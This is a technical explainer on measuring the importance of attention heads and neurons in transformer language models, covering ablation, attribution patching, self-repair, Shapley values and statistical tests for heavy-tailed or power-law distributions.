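# Heavy-tailed distributions of component importance in neural networks

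## What would it mean for a few components to do most of the work?

A component of a neural network is any part that researchers can score or remove on its own, usually an attention head or a neuron. A language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads and anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of neurons. Researchers score components by ablation (replacing a component's output and measuring what changes) or by attribution (calculating how much each component contributes to the model's output), and they often report that a few matter far more than the rest. The distribution of component importance describes how many components score high, how many score low, and how far the highest scores are above the middle ones.

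Some papers go further and call the pattern a power law, the kind of distribution that describes city sizes fairly well. The shape matters for mechanistic interpretability, which means understanding a model by studying its parts, and for pruning, which means deleting parts to make a model smaller or faster. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and from models whose weights anyone can download.

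### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient model for counting parts. It has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. It predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, from a vocabulary of 50,257. The model first turns each input token into a vector of 768 numbers, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

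GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention stage of twelve heads that work in parallel, for a total of 144 heads. A head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each token so far, uses the weights to sum vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that the outputs of a layer's heads add up, so one can treat each head as a separate part.

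The other stage is the feed-forward block, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the stream at one position. The matrix $W_1$ turns 768 numbers into 3,072, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each of these separately, and $W_2$ brings the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate numbers is the activation of one neuron. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) lists these dimensions for the architecture, and over twelve layers they give 36,864 neurons.

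A neuron's contribution to the stream is its activation $a_j$ times a fixed vector $w_j$, a column of $W_2$. So at the end of the model the stream is one long sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{i=1}^{144} \text{head}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{36{,}864} a_j w_j + \text{biases}$$

A final matrix, the unembedding, converts this vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another formula turns the logits into probabilities. If we hold fixed a rescaling step called layer normalization, each logit is a sum of 37,008 contributions from heads and neurons, plus the embedding and the biases. This sum separates out only what each component contributes directly. A head in the second layer also changes the input of every component after it, and those effects are counted in the later components' contributions.

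The usual measure of how well the model predicts is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A component's importance is always measured by its effect on some chosen output, and the choice can change the ranking. Studies of a narrow task often use the difference between two logits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people, such as one that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. A head could matter a great deal to that gap and hardly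 at all to the average loss over a large collection of text, where such sentences are rare.

### Concentrated, heavy-tailed, or a power law

Importance is concentrated if the top few components hold most of the total. This does not require a heavy tail. Suppose that fourteen of the 144 heads, all equally strong, held 90 percent of the total, and the other 130 split the rest evenly. Importance would be very concentrated, but the scores would have only two levels and no tail. Concentration alone would still help someone trying to understand the model, because studying fourteen heads would account for most of what the heads do. Someone pruning the model would start with the other 130, though removing them all at once may do more or less damage than the sum of their scores.

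In a heavy-tailed distribution of importance scores, the number of components above a given score falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the score rises, so scores many times the typical one are comparatively common. If importance is distributed this way, someone who examines twenty attention heads at random will probably miss the extreme ones and underestimate how large scores can get. Pruning by a random or uniform rule is also risky, because it may remove those extreme components.

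Under a power law, the number of components that score above a threshold falls as a fixed power of that threshold. For example, if each doubling of the threshold halves the count and 64 components score above 1, then 32 score above 2 and 16 above 4. The count falls by the same proportion with each doubling, so there is no natural break between the components that matter and those that do not, and any cut-off for "the important heads" is a convention. A power law would also let a researcher extrapolate, within limits, from the scores already measured to estimate how many components make up a given share of the total score.

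The claims grow more specific in that order, but a more specific claim does not always imply the less specific ones. Every power law is heavy-tailed, but a heavy tail does not guarantee much concentration. A narrow lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the score follows a bell curve) is heavy-tailed by definition, yet it can leave the top tenth of components with about 15 percent of the total, compared with 10 percent under an even split.

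Evidence of a heavy tail is often treated as evidence of a power law. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025), which concerns weight matrices rather than the importance of components, distinguishes the two. It uses the exponential as the minimal benchmark and counts a significantly better power-law fit as evidence of a heavy tail. It also warns that a lognormal may fit the same data as well as a power law or better, and that statistical tests cannot reliably separate the two distributions unless the dataset is exceptionally large. A set of 144 heads is too small for these tests to separate them reliably.

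### One prediction, one task, or all text

The same model can look very uneven or almost perfectly even, depending on how much text is used to score its components. The table below uses invented numbers for a model with five components and shows the percentage of the work that each does for five predictions.

| Prediction | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capital city | 78 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
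| A closing bracket | 5 | 80 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| A repeated name | 6 | 5 | 77 | 5 | 7 |
| A plural verb | 4 | 7 | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| The result of a sum | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 77 |
| **Average** | **20.2** | **20.4** | **19.6** | **20.0** | **19.8** |

In every prediction, one component accounts for more than three quarters of the total importance. That component is different each time, so the average importance is nearly equal across components. The averages in the bottom row therefore show that importance is not concentrated for text in general, but they don't show the concentration within each prediction.

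A very uneven average implies that typical predictions are uneven too, but an even average doesn't show whether they are. If all scores are positive and each row adds up to 100, the top component's share of the average can't exceed the average of the rows' top shares, because no component can score higher in a row than that row's own top component.

Research on circuits, sets of connected components that carry out some computation, already separates the narrower scopes. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, derived from a whole dataset of similar questions, from circuits for a single query. Wang and colleagues worked at the level of a task. They traced the bulk of the name-completion task to 26 heads, or 18 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small. They reported the share as 1.1 percent because they counted each head separately at each token position. Wu and Barez (2025),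 in *Query Circuits*, worked at the level of one prediction. In a model of about a billion parameters, 1.3 percent of the connections between heads and MLP blocks recovered on average about 60 percent of the model's performance on a single multiple-choice question.

Real models resemble the invented table to a fair extent when the parts are neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the top-scoring tenth of the parts for each of 1,000 examples in each of six tasks. They then measured how much of each selection belonged to a common set of parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. The median overlap was 88.6 percent for heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9 percent for single neurons. A second attribution method gave 78.4 and 4.5 percent. Some of the gap may come from noise in the scores, a problem Wu and Barez also met when they scored connections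 on one query at a time, but the gap is large and appeared with both methods.

Even within a single task, different versions may depend on different components. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the same task, such as name completion with two people and with three. A circuit from one version worked for another in fewer than half of the pairs. Similarly, for image classifiers, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, reviewed experiments in which removing a single neuron usually had little effect on overall accuracy, although some of the highly selective neurons were critical for recognizing one particular class.

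For broad text, indirect evidence comes from work on saving computation by skipping inactive parts. *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) counts the neurons that at least one text in a batch activates. In OPT-66b, the model examined, each token activates few neurons, but the combined set quickly approaches the whole layer as the batch grows, except in the early layers, where it stays small. The paper also describes the sparsity of attention heads as stable across batch sizes, but this does not imply that the same few heads are always used, because each text selects its own heads and different texts may select entirely different ones.

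A full combined set doesn't show that neurons are used equally often, because it counts a neuron that one text in a hundred activates the same as one that every text activates. Activation is also not the same as importance. *Deja Vu* (2023), an earlier system of this kind, reported that the number of active heads and neurons grew more slowly than the batch, and took this as a sign of a power law rather than uniform use. But growth also slows under uniform use, because the selections overlap. If every text used a random tenth of the neurons, two texts together would use 19 percent rather than 20, and 32 texts about 97 percent. Supporting even the weaker claim of uneven use would require showing that growth slows by more than this.

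### Hard to do without

People often call a component "important" when it contributes a large share of the model's output, and also when the model performs badly without it, but these are different properties.

Lewontin (1974), in *Annotation*, an essay on causes in genetics, imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks gives each man's share. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to ask what share each man built. The example can be extended to ten bricklayers and one mixer. Each bricklayer lays a tenth of the wall, and if one stays home, the other nine finish a little later. If the mixer stays home, the wall can't be built, even though he lays no bricks.

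Wang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name to the output do a large share of the final step. When they knocked out these heads, backup heads partly replaced them. Knocking out the first MLP block also hurt performance on the task. Performance stayed good when they knocked out any one of the other eleven blocks, but the model couldn't do the task when they knocked out all eleven together.

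Lewontin's objection also applies to the long sum above. Direct contributions to a logit add up, but effects that pass through later components do not. Wu and Barez note that corrupting two connections together has a different effect from the sum of corrupting each separately. A component's percentage of "the work" therefore depends on a convention for dividing joint effects.

Li and Subramani's experiments show that a component can be important to a task without being specific to it. They removed each task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks, then removed the circuits of the other tasks and compared the loss of accuracy. Under their main method, the losses differed by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 29.4 for circuits of neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one of the three heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text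 token, whatever the task. Addition was a partial exception, since removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. Otherwise, a component that scored high on science questions was often necessary for every task. Someone pruning the model should keep such a component, but it will not explain how the model answers science questions.

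## How is the importance of a head or neuron measured?

Researchers score heads and neurons in five main ways, which measure different things and differ greatly in how much compute they need. The table shows the compute needed to score all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one prompt. A forward pass is one ordinary run of the model. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute and calculates how sensitive an output is to every number inside the model.

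| Score | What it measures | Cost for 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Change in the output when something else replaces one head's output | About 145 forward passes |
| Gradient approximation | An estimate of that change | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| Direct attribution | What the head itself adds to a logit | 1 forward pass |
| Shapley value | Average effect of adding the head to subsets of the other heads | About 2 × 10⁴³ forward passes for the exact value, thousands for an estimate |
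| Learned gate | Whether the head stays on when a training procedure may turn any head down | A short training run on a whole dataset |

The gap in computation is even wider for neurons. Ablating GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons one at a time on a thousand prompts takes about 37 million forward passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treated each neuron at each position as a separate part of Chinchilla 70B, a much larger model from DeepMind. In *AtP*, they put the number of separate ablations at 2.7 billion for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

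### Removing one component

The single-ablation score is the average rise in the loss when a value $r$ replaces $a_i(x)$, the output of component $i$ on input $x$, and the later components respond to the change:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss}(x \mid a_i := r) - \text{loss}(x)\big]$$

Later components need some input, so the researcher has to choose a value for $r$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the main options:

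- Zero ablation sets $r$ to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching, uses its output on a version of the same prompt with the relevant detail changed, such as different names.
- Optimal ablation, their own proposal, uses whichever constant gives the lowest average loss.

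The choice of replacement matters because replacing a component's output deletes the information it conveyed about the input and may also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Suppose a head writes the same large vector on every input. The vector carries no information about the input, and mean ablation gives the head a score of zero, but zero ablation may give it a very high score because the later layers have never run without that vector.

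On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, replacing the output of the median head or MLP block with the optimal constant did 11 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18 percent as much as using a resampled output, and 33 percent as much as using the mean. None of these replacements carries any information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage to spoofing. The methods also rank components differently, with a rank correlation with counterfactual ablation of 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. A long upper tail in zero-ablation scores could therefore consist partly of components with large constant outputs.

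Counterfactual ablation is the narrowest of these measures. It replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on a second prompt that shares most of the same words. A head that only detects that the text is in English produces nearly the same output on both, so it scores about zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

The choice of replacement can matter even more when researchers test whether a small circuit is sufficient by keeping it and replacing everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), 33 percent of predictions were preserved when zeros replaced the other components, but only 3 percent were when resampled outputs did. When the test instead replaced the circuit and kept the rest, the choice of replacement changed the result by only seven percentage points.

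### Estimating the change from a slope

Attribution patching estimates the effect of counterfactual ablation for every component at once. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the slope of the loss with respect to that output, taken in the intact model:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \big(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}(x)}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered prompt. The estimate is exact if the loss changes linearly between the two outputs, and poor if the loss curves sharply.

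Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the estimate can be much too small. The first is when the curve is flat at the starting point. Suppose a head gives 99.8 percent of its attention to one token and the replacement would reduce this to 0.2 percent. Attention weights follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at 99.8 percent, so extrapolating from the slope there gives a fall of about 2.5 percentage points instead of 99.6. The second is when a component's direct effect and its effect through later components nearly cancel. If these are +1.00 and −0.90, the true effect is 0.10, but overestimating the size of the −0.90 by 10 percent reduces the estimate to 0.01.

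The correction for flat gradients is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. The correction for cancellation is to repeat the backward pass many times, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. Both corrections take far less compute than ablating every component.

The errors can be as uneven as the importance scores themselves. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80 percent of the error on GPT-2. A few badly estimated components can therefore change the shape of the upper tail. Researchers commonly run the real ablation on the components with the highest estimates, but this misses important components that the estimate ranked too low. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a reliability score for each component and a correction for the unreliable ones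 that uses curvature as well as slope.

### Reading off the direct contribution

Direct attribution uses the long sum that makes up the final residual stream. If $c_i$ is the vector that component $i$ writes, $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, and $s$ is the number by which layer normalization divides the stream, the component's direct effect on the logit of $t$ is

$$\text{DE}_i = \frac{u_t \cdot c_i}{s}$$

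One forward pass gives the direct effects of all heads and neurons. A head that only passes information to later heads may have a direct effect of zero, even if the prediction depends on it.

Ablating a component often does much less damage than losing its direct effect alone would, even though ablation removes that effect and may also disrupt later components.

### Why single ablation misleads

Suppose two heads carry the same information and the model needs only one copy. Removing either head alone doesn't change the loss, so single ablation gives each a score of zero. But pruning both because of those scores would increase the loss by, say, 5 units.

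Single-ablation scores can also overstate importance. If the model needs two heads for the same computation, removing either one lowers performance by 5, and so does removing both. The two scores add up to 10, although the combined effect is only 5. Because single-ablation scores have no fixed total, a statement such as "the top ten heads hold 80 percent of the importance" means little when it is based on them.

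After researchers found backup heads in GPT-2 small, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation across a whole model in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that it could complete only by recalling a fact. They ablated whole attention and MLP layers instead of single heads, replacing the layers' outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts, and recorded how the direct effects of later layers changed.

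For most prompts and layers, the direct effect of a layer was larger than the damage from ablating it. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variance in how later contributions changed. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect.

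Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with single heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They defined self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports this effect, called self-repair, for many heads in the later layers of models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, measured on the 2 percent of tokens where each head contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the logit rose after the ablation.

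When a head is removed, layer normalization can offset part of the loss. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so layer normalization divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose a logit of 10 includes 0.5 from one head, and removing the head scales everything else up by 2 percent. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but warned against treating the figure as precise. The rescaling happens even for heads in the last layer, where no later component can compensate.

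They also argued that self-repair rarely changes which components count as important, because importance is "extremely heavy-tailed" and even a large reduction leaves the top components on top. They gave no statistical test of the distribution. Their argument also covers only which components rank at the top, which is enough for finding a circuit but not for establishing a power law. If self-repair makes up for 70 percent of one leading head's contribution and 10 percent of another's, both may stay near the top while the gap between their scores changes greatly.

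### Backups or counterweights

Recent papers disagree about what the compensating components did before the ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as dormant backups. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name-copying heads reduced the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing those three together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

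Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect. No score computed from these alone can tell them apart. Their alternative is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and to rank heads by the increase:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

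Here $S$ is the set of main heads, $\delta_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating head $u$ in the intact model, $\delta_{u \mid S}$ is the change from ablating $u$ when the heads in $S$ are already ablated, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. With this ranking, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for single ablation. The method needs only about twice as many forward passes as single ablation, but the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

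Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are active all along. On their account, a later component opposes an earlier one in the intact model, and removing the earlier one ends the opposition. To test this, they changed the signal from one or two key neurons by degrees instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should show a threshold, whereas the contribution of a standing counterweight should change in a straight line:

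$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The signal strength $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Zero, mean and resample ablation each correspond to some value of $\lambda$, but the researcher doesn't control which, so the three methods can produce different amounts of apparent repair.

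In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later directions (neurons and similar small units) followed the line, and 52 of them were counterweights. On name completion in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because these directions write or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among neurons in general.

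Components often seem to oppose each other even when nothing is ablated, at least at the level of whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions but still shows self-repair, so this pattern can't fully explain self-repair.

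Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the two responses separately in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. After they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model compensated by 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the right name contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, all other components contributed a net 0.51, and normalization contributed the rest. The 0.51 could also include some reduced suppression, because it combines every remaining head and MLP layer.

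How much the rest of the model repaired the loss of heads also depended on model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits, a 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, but the output of a 12-billion-parameter model still fell by 0.38. Heads with the same direct effect would therefore have a joint ablation score near zero in the small model and a substantial one in the large model, so differences in ablation scores between model sizes reflect repair as well as importance.

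### Dividing the credit for joint effects

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with redundancy by considering every combination of components. Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which the components in $S$ lower the loss when all the others are missing, and let $n$ be the number of components. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

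where $N$ is the full set. This is equivalent to restoring the components one at a time in a random order, noting how much each lowers the loss when its turn comes, and averaging over all orders. With the two redundant heads, whichever comes first lowers the loss by 5 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 2.5.

A head's Shapley value is the average amount by which restoring it lowers the loss, taken over every order in which the removed heads could be restored. These values always add up to the total effect, so each head's share of importance is well defined. However, a head that the model can spare can get the same score as one that it can't. Suppose that removing two heads raises the loss by 5. If either head is enough to undo the damage, the first one restored lowers the loss by 5, and if the model needs both, the second one does. Each head's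 average is 2.5 in both cases. Shapley values also divide importance among copies, so if ten interchangeable heads shared the same total effect, each would get 0.5 and none would appear in the upper tail.

The exact calculation is possible only for small sets. Twelve heads have 4,096 subsets, and each extra head doubles the number. Researchers usually sample orders instead. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B. An expert is a complete feed-forward block, and each layer routes its input among eight of them. Some experts were harmful, and removing the lowest-scoring one slightly improved accuracy on school mathematics problems. One drawback is that many subsets leave out most of the model, so part of the average comes from networks that barely work.

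*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) saves computation by considering only single heads and pairs. It defines value as the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, which measures how varied they are, rather than as the loss. Its formula for pairs has the opposite sign from its general definition, so a head's score rises when the head shares information with others, though it should fall.

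Learned gates avoid enumerating combinations. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiplied the output of each head by a number $G_h$ between 0 and 1 and adjusted all these numbers together, leaving the model's own weights alone. They minimized

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The left-hand term rewards good predictions. The other term, in which $\sigma^{-1}$ is an increasing function, pushes gates open when $\lambda$ is positive and closed when it is negative. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates with each sign of $\lambda$. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open when $\lambda$ is negative, interferes with the task if its gate stays closed when $\lambda$ is positive, and is irrelevant if its gate opens and closes with the sign of $\lambda$. The fit takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

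When the fitting procedure pushes gates to close, it can switch off one of two redundant heads as long as the other stays on, and chance may decide which. The two heads could then score 1 and 0 in one fit and 0 and 1 in the next. Nam and colleagues saw this kind of instability when they repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. On a syntax task, between 68 and 73 percent of heads in each of four Llama models counted as helpful in at least one fit, but fewer than 2 percent did in all ten. They concluded that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. A ranking from one fit therefore depends on which set the procedure found.

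### Positive, negative and absolute totals

Most of these scores can be negative, because some components work against the output in question. The share held by the top components therefore depends on what counts as the total. Suppose a prediction has 163 contributions: +6, +3 and +2, one hundred of −0.05, and sixty of +0.05.

| Total | Size | 90 percent of it | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
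| Net (positive minus negative) | 9 | 8.1 | 2 |
| Positive contributions only | 14 | 12.6 | 35 |
| Absolute values | 19 | 17.1 | 125 |

The two largest contributions add up to 9, which equals the net total. Adding the third raises the sum to 122 percent of the net total, and the small negative contributions later bring it back down. Reaching 90 percent of the positive total takes the three large contributions plus 32 small ones, while 90 percent of the absolute total takes those three plus 122 small ones.

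The same scores can therefore show that about 1 percent of components account for nearly all of the logit or that 77 percent are needed, depending on which total is used. The net total is useful for finding how few components could reproduce the logit, but it is misleading when positive and negative contributions almost cancel, because a single component can then account for several hundred percent of it. The absolute total avoids this problem, but it gives a lot of weight to small contributions when there are many of them, as there are among the thousands of neurons in a real model.

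A similar choice arises when researchers average over inputs. They can average the signed effects and then take the absolute value, or take the absolute value on each input and then average:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_x[\Delta_i(x)]\,\big| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|\Delta_i(x)|\,\big]$$

If removing a head raises the loss by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the left-hand formula gives 0 and the right-hand formula gives 1. Kramár and colleagues took the absolute value of their gradient estimate for each prompt pair, so that opposite effects would not cancel out and hide a component that matters on individual prompts.

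The drawback of averaging absolute changes is that any component whose effect fluctuates gets a positive score. Suppose that removing any one of four heads raises the loss by 1, while removing any one of the other 140 changes it only by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we average the signed effects over 1,000 prompts, the noise almost disappears, and the four heads hold about 92 percent of the total. If we average the absolute changes, each useless head scores about 0.08, however many prompts we add. The 140 useless heads then total about 11, and the share of the other four falls to 26 percent.

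Repeating each resample ablation on the same prompt with several different replacements can reveal such noise. A real effect will mostly keep its sign, while noise will change sign about half the time.

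## How can a power law be told from other uneven distributions?

Almost any list of importance scores is uneven, so deciding whether the scores have a heavy tail, or specifically follow a power law, requires an exact definition and a way to rule out other distributions. The tools come from statistics and physics, where researchers have claimed power laws for wealth, word frequencies, earthquakes and many other quantities, and later withdrawn some of those claims.

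### The formula and its exponent

A power law describes the scores above some minimum $x_{\min}$. The probability that a score is at least $x$, known as the survival function, is

$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

The density, which is the negative of this function's slope, falls as $x^{-\alpha}$. In the earlier example, where each doubling of the threshold halves the number of components, $\alpha$ is 2.

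To get the form that appears on a rank plot, sort $n$ scores from largest to smallest. The score at rank $r$ has $r$ scores at or above it, counting itself, so $r/n$ is an estimate of the survival function at that score. Setting the two equal and solving for the score gives

$$x_r \approx x_{\min}\left(\frac{n}{r}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)} \propto r^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}$$

*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) derives the same relation for frequencies, such as those of words in a text. With $\alpha = 2$ the scores fall as $r^{-1}$, so the tenth head has a tenth of the top head's score. With $\alpha = 3$ they fall as $r^{-0.5}$, so the tenth head has about a third of the top head's score.

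The exponent also determines whether the mean and standard deviation of a sample are reliable. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* showed that the mean of a power law is infinite when $\alpha$ is 2 or less, and the variance is infinite when $\alpha$ is 3 or less. Any actual set of 144 scores has a finite mean, but when the distribution's mean is infinite, the average of one sample is a poor guide to the average of the next, because occasionally a sample contains a single score large enough to outweigh all the others. When the variance is infinite, the standard deviation is similarly unstable. A rule that flags every head more than three standard deviations above the mean would then be unreliable, since the largest head inflates the standard deviation used to judge it.

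Newman also worked out that the largest of $n$ scores from a power law grows as $n^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. With ten times as many components, the top score would be about ten times as large if $\alpha$ is 2, and about three times as large if $\alpha$ is 3. Under an exponential distribution, the same increase in components would add only 2.3 times the mean score to the expected top score.

For $\alpha$ above 2, the top fraction $P$ of components holds a share

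$$W = P^{(\alpha-2)/(\alpha-1)}$$

of the total. The top tenth holds about 32 percent when $\alpha$ is 3 and about 81 percent when $\alpha$ is 2.1. At 2 or below, the share of even the top 1 percent approaches the whole as the number of components grows.

### Concentration without a heavy tail

A large top share is not enough to establish a power law. The table compares four possible shapes for the scores of 144 heads. In the exponential row, the scores have the spacing that an exponential distribution gives on average. The bottom row is the earlier two-level example, in which fourteen equally strong heads hold 90 percent of the total.

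| Shape of the scores | Heavy tail | Top head | Top ten heads | Gini coefficient | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $r^{-1}$ | Yes | 18% | 53% | 0.65 | 19 |
| Power law, $r^{-0.5}$ | Yes | 4.4% | 22% | 0.29 | 92 |
| Exponential | No | 3.9% | 25% | 0.50 | 73 |
| Two levels | No | 6.4% | 64% | 0.80 | 17 |

The top ten heads hold a larger share of the importance under the exponential distribution than under the flatter power law, and a larger share still under the two-level distribution. We should therefore expect ten heads out of 144 to hold a quarter of the importance under a distribution without a heavy tail. A share of 53 percent would count against an exponential distribution, but not against a two-level distribution or a wide lognormal.

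The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income, summarizes the whole distribution in one number. It is computed from the Lorenz curve, which gives the share of the total held by each bottom fraction of the population. If everyone has the same income, this curve is a diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve, so it is 0 under perfect equality and close to 1 when one member of a large population holds everything.

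Two distributions with very different tails can have the same Gini coefficient. It is exactly 0.5 for both an exponential distribution and a power law with $\alpha = 2.5$, but the top 1 percent hold 5.6 percent of the total under the exponential and 21.5 percent under the power law. The exponential offsets this with more inequality lower down, where its bottom half holds a smaller share. More generally, when two Lorenz curves cross, neither distribution is plainly more unequal, and an index ranks them only by the weight it gives to different parts of the curve (Banerjee, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2020, *Inequality Measures*).

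The participation ratio estimates how many components effectively share the total:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The participation ratio equals 144 if all 144 heads have the same score and 1 if only one head has a nonzero score. Because it squares the scores, it depends mainly on the largest ones and changes little with differences among the small ones. It can't show the shape of the tail either, since it is similar for the steep power law in the table (19) and the two-level distribution (17). Both indices also assume scores that are zero or positive, so a researcher must first decide how to handle components with negative scores, which work against the output.

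A split near 80/20, in which a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the effects, is also weak evidence of a power law, though people often treat it as a sign of one. The "80/20 rule" goes back to Vilfredo Pareto, the economist who first studied power laws in wealth. Hippeläinen (2026), in *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule*, pointed out that under mild conditions every distribution has some fraction $p$ of causes that produces $1-p$ of the effects, so the rule distinguishes distributions only by the value of $p$. For exponential samples he calculated a $p$ of about 0.26 with 100 observations, 0.21 with 1,000 and 0.15 with 100,000. An exponential distribution can therefore produce a split near 80/20 at common sample sizes. Six datasets that plausibly followed a power law gave more extreme values, between 0.02 and 0.15.

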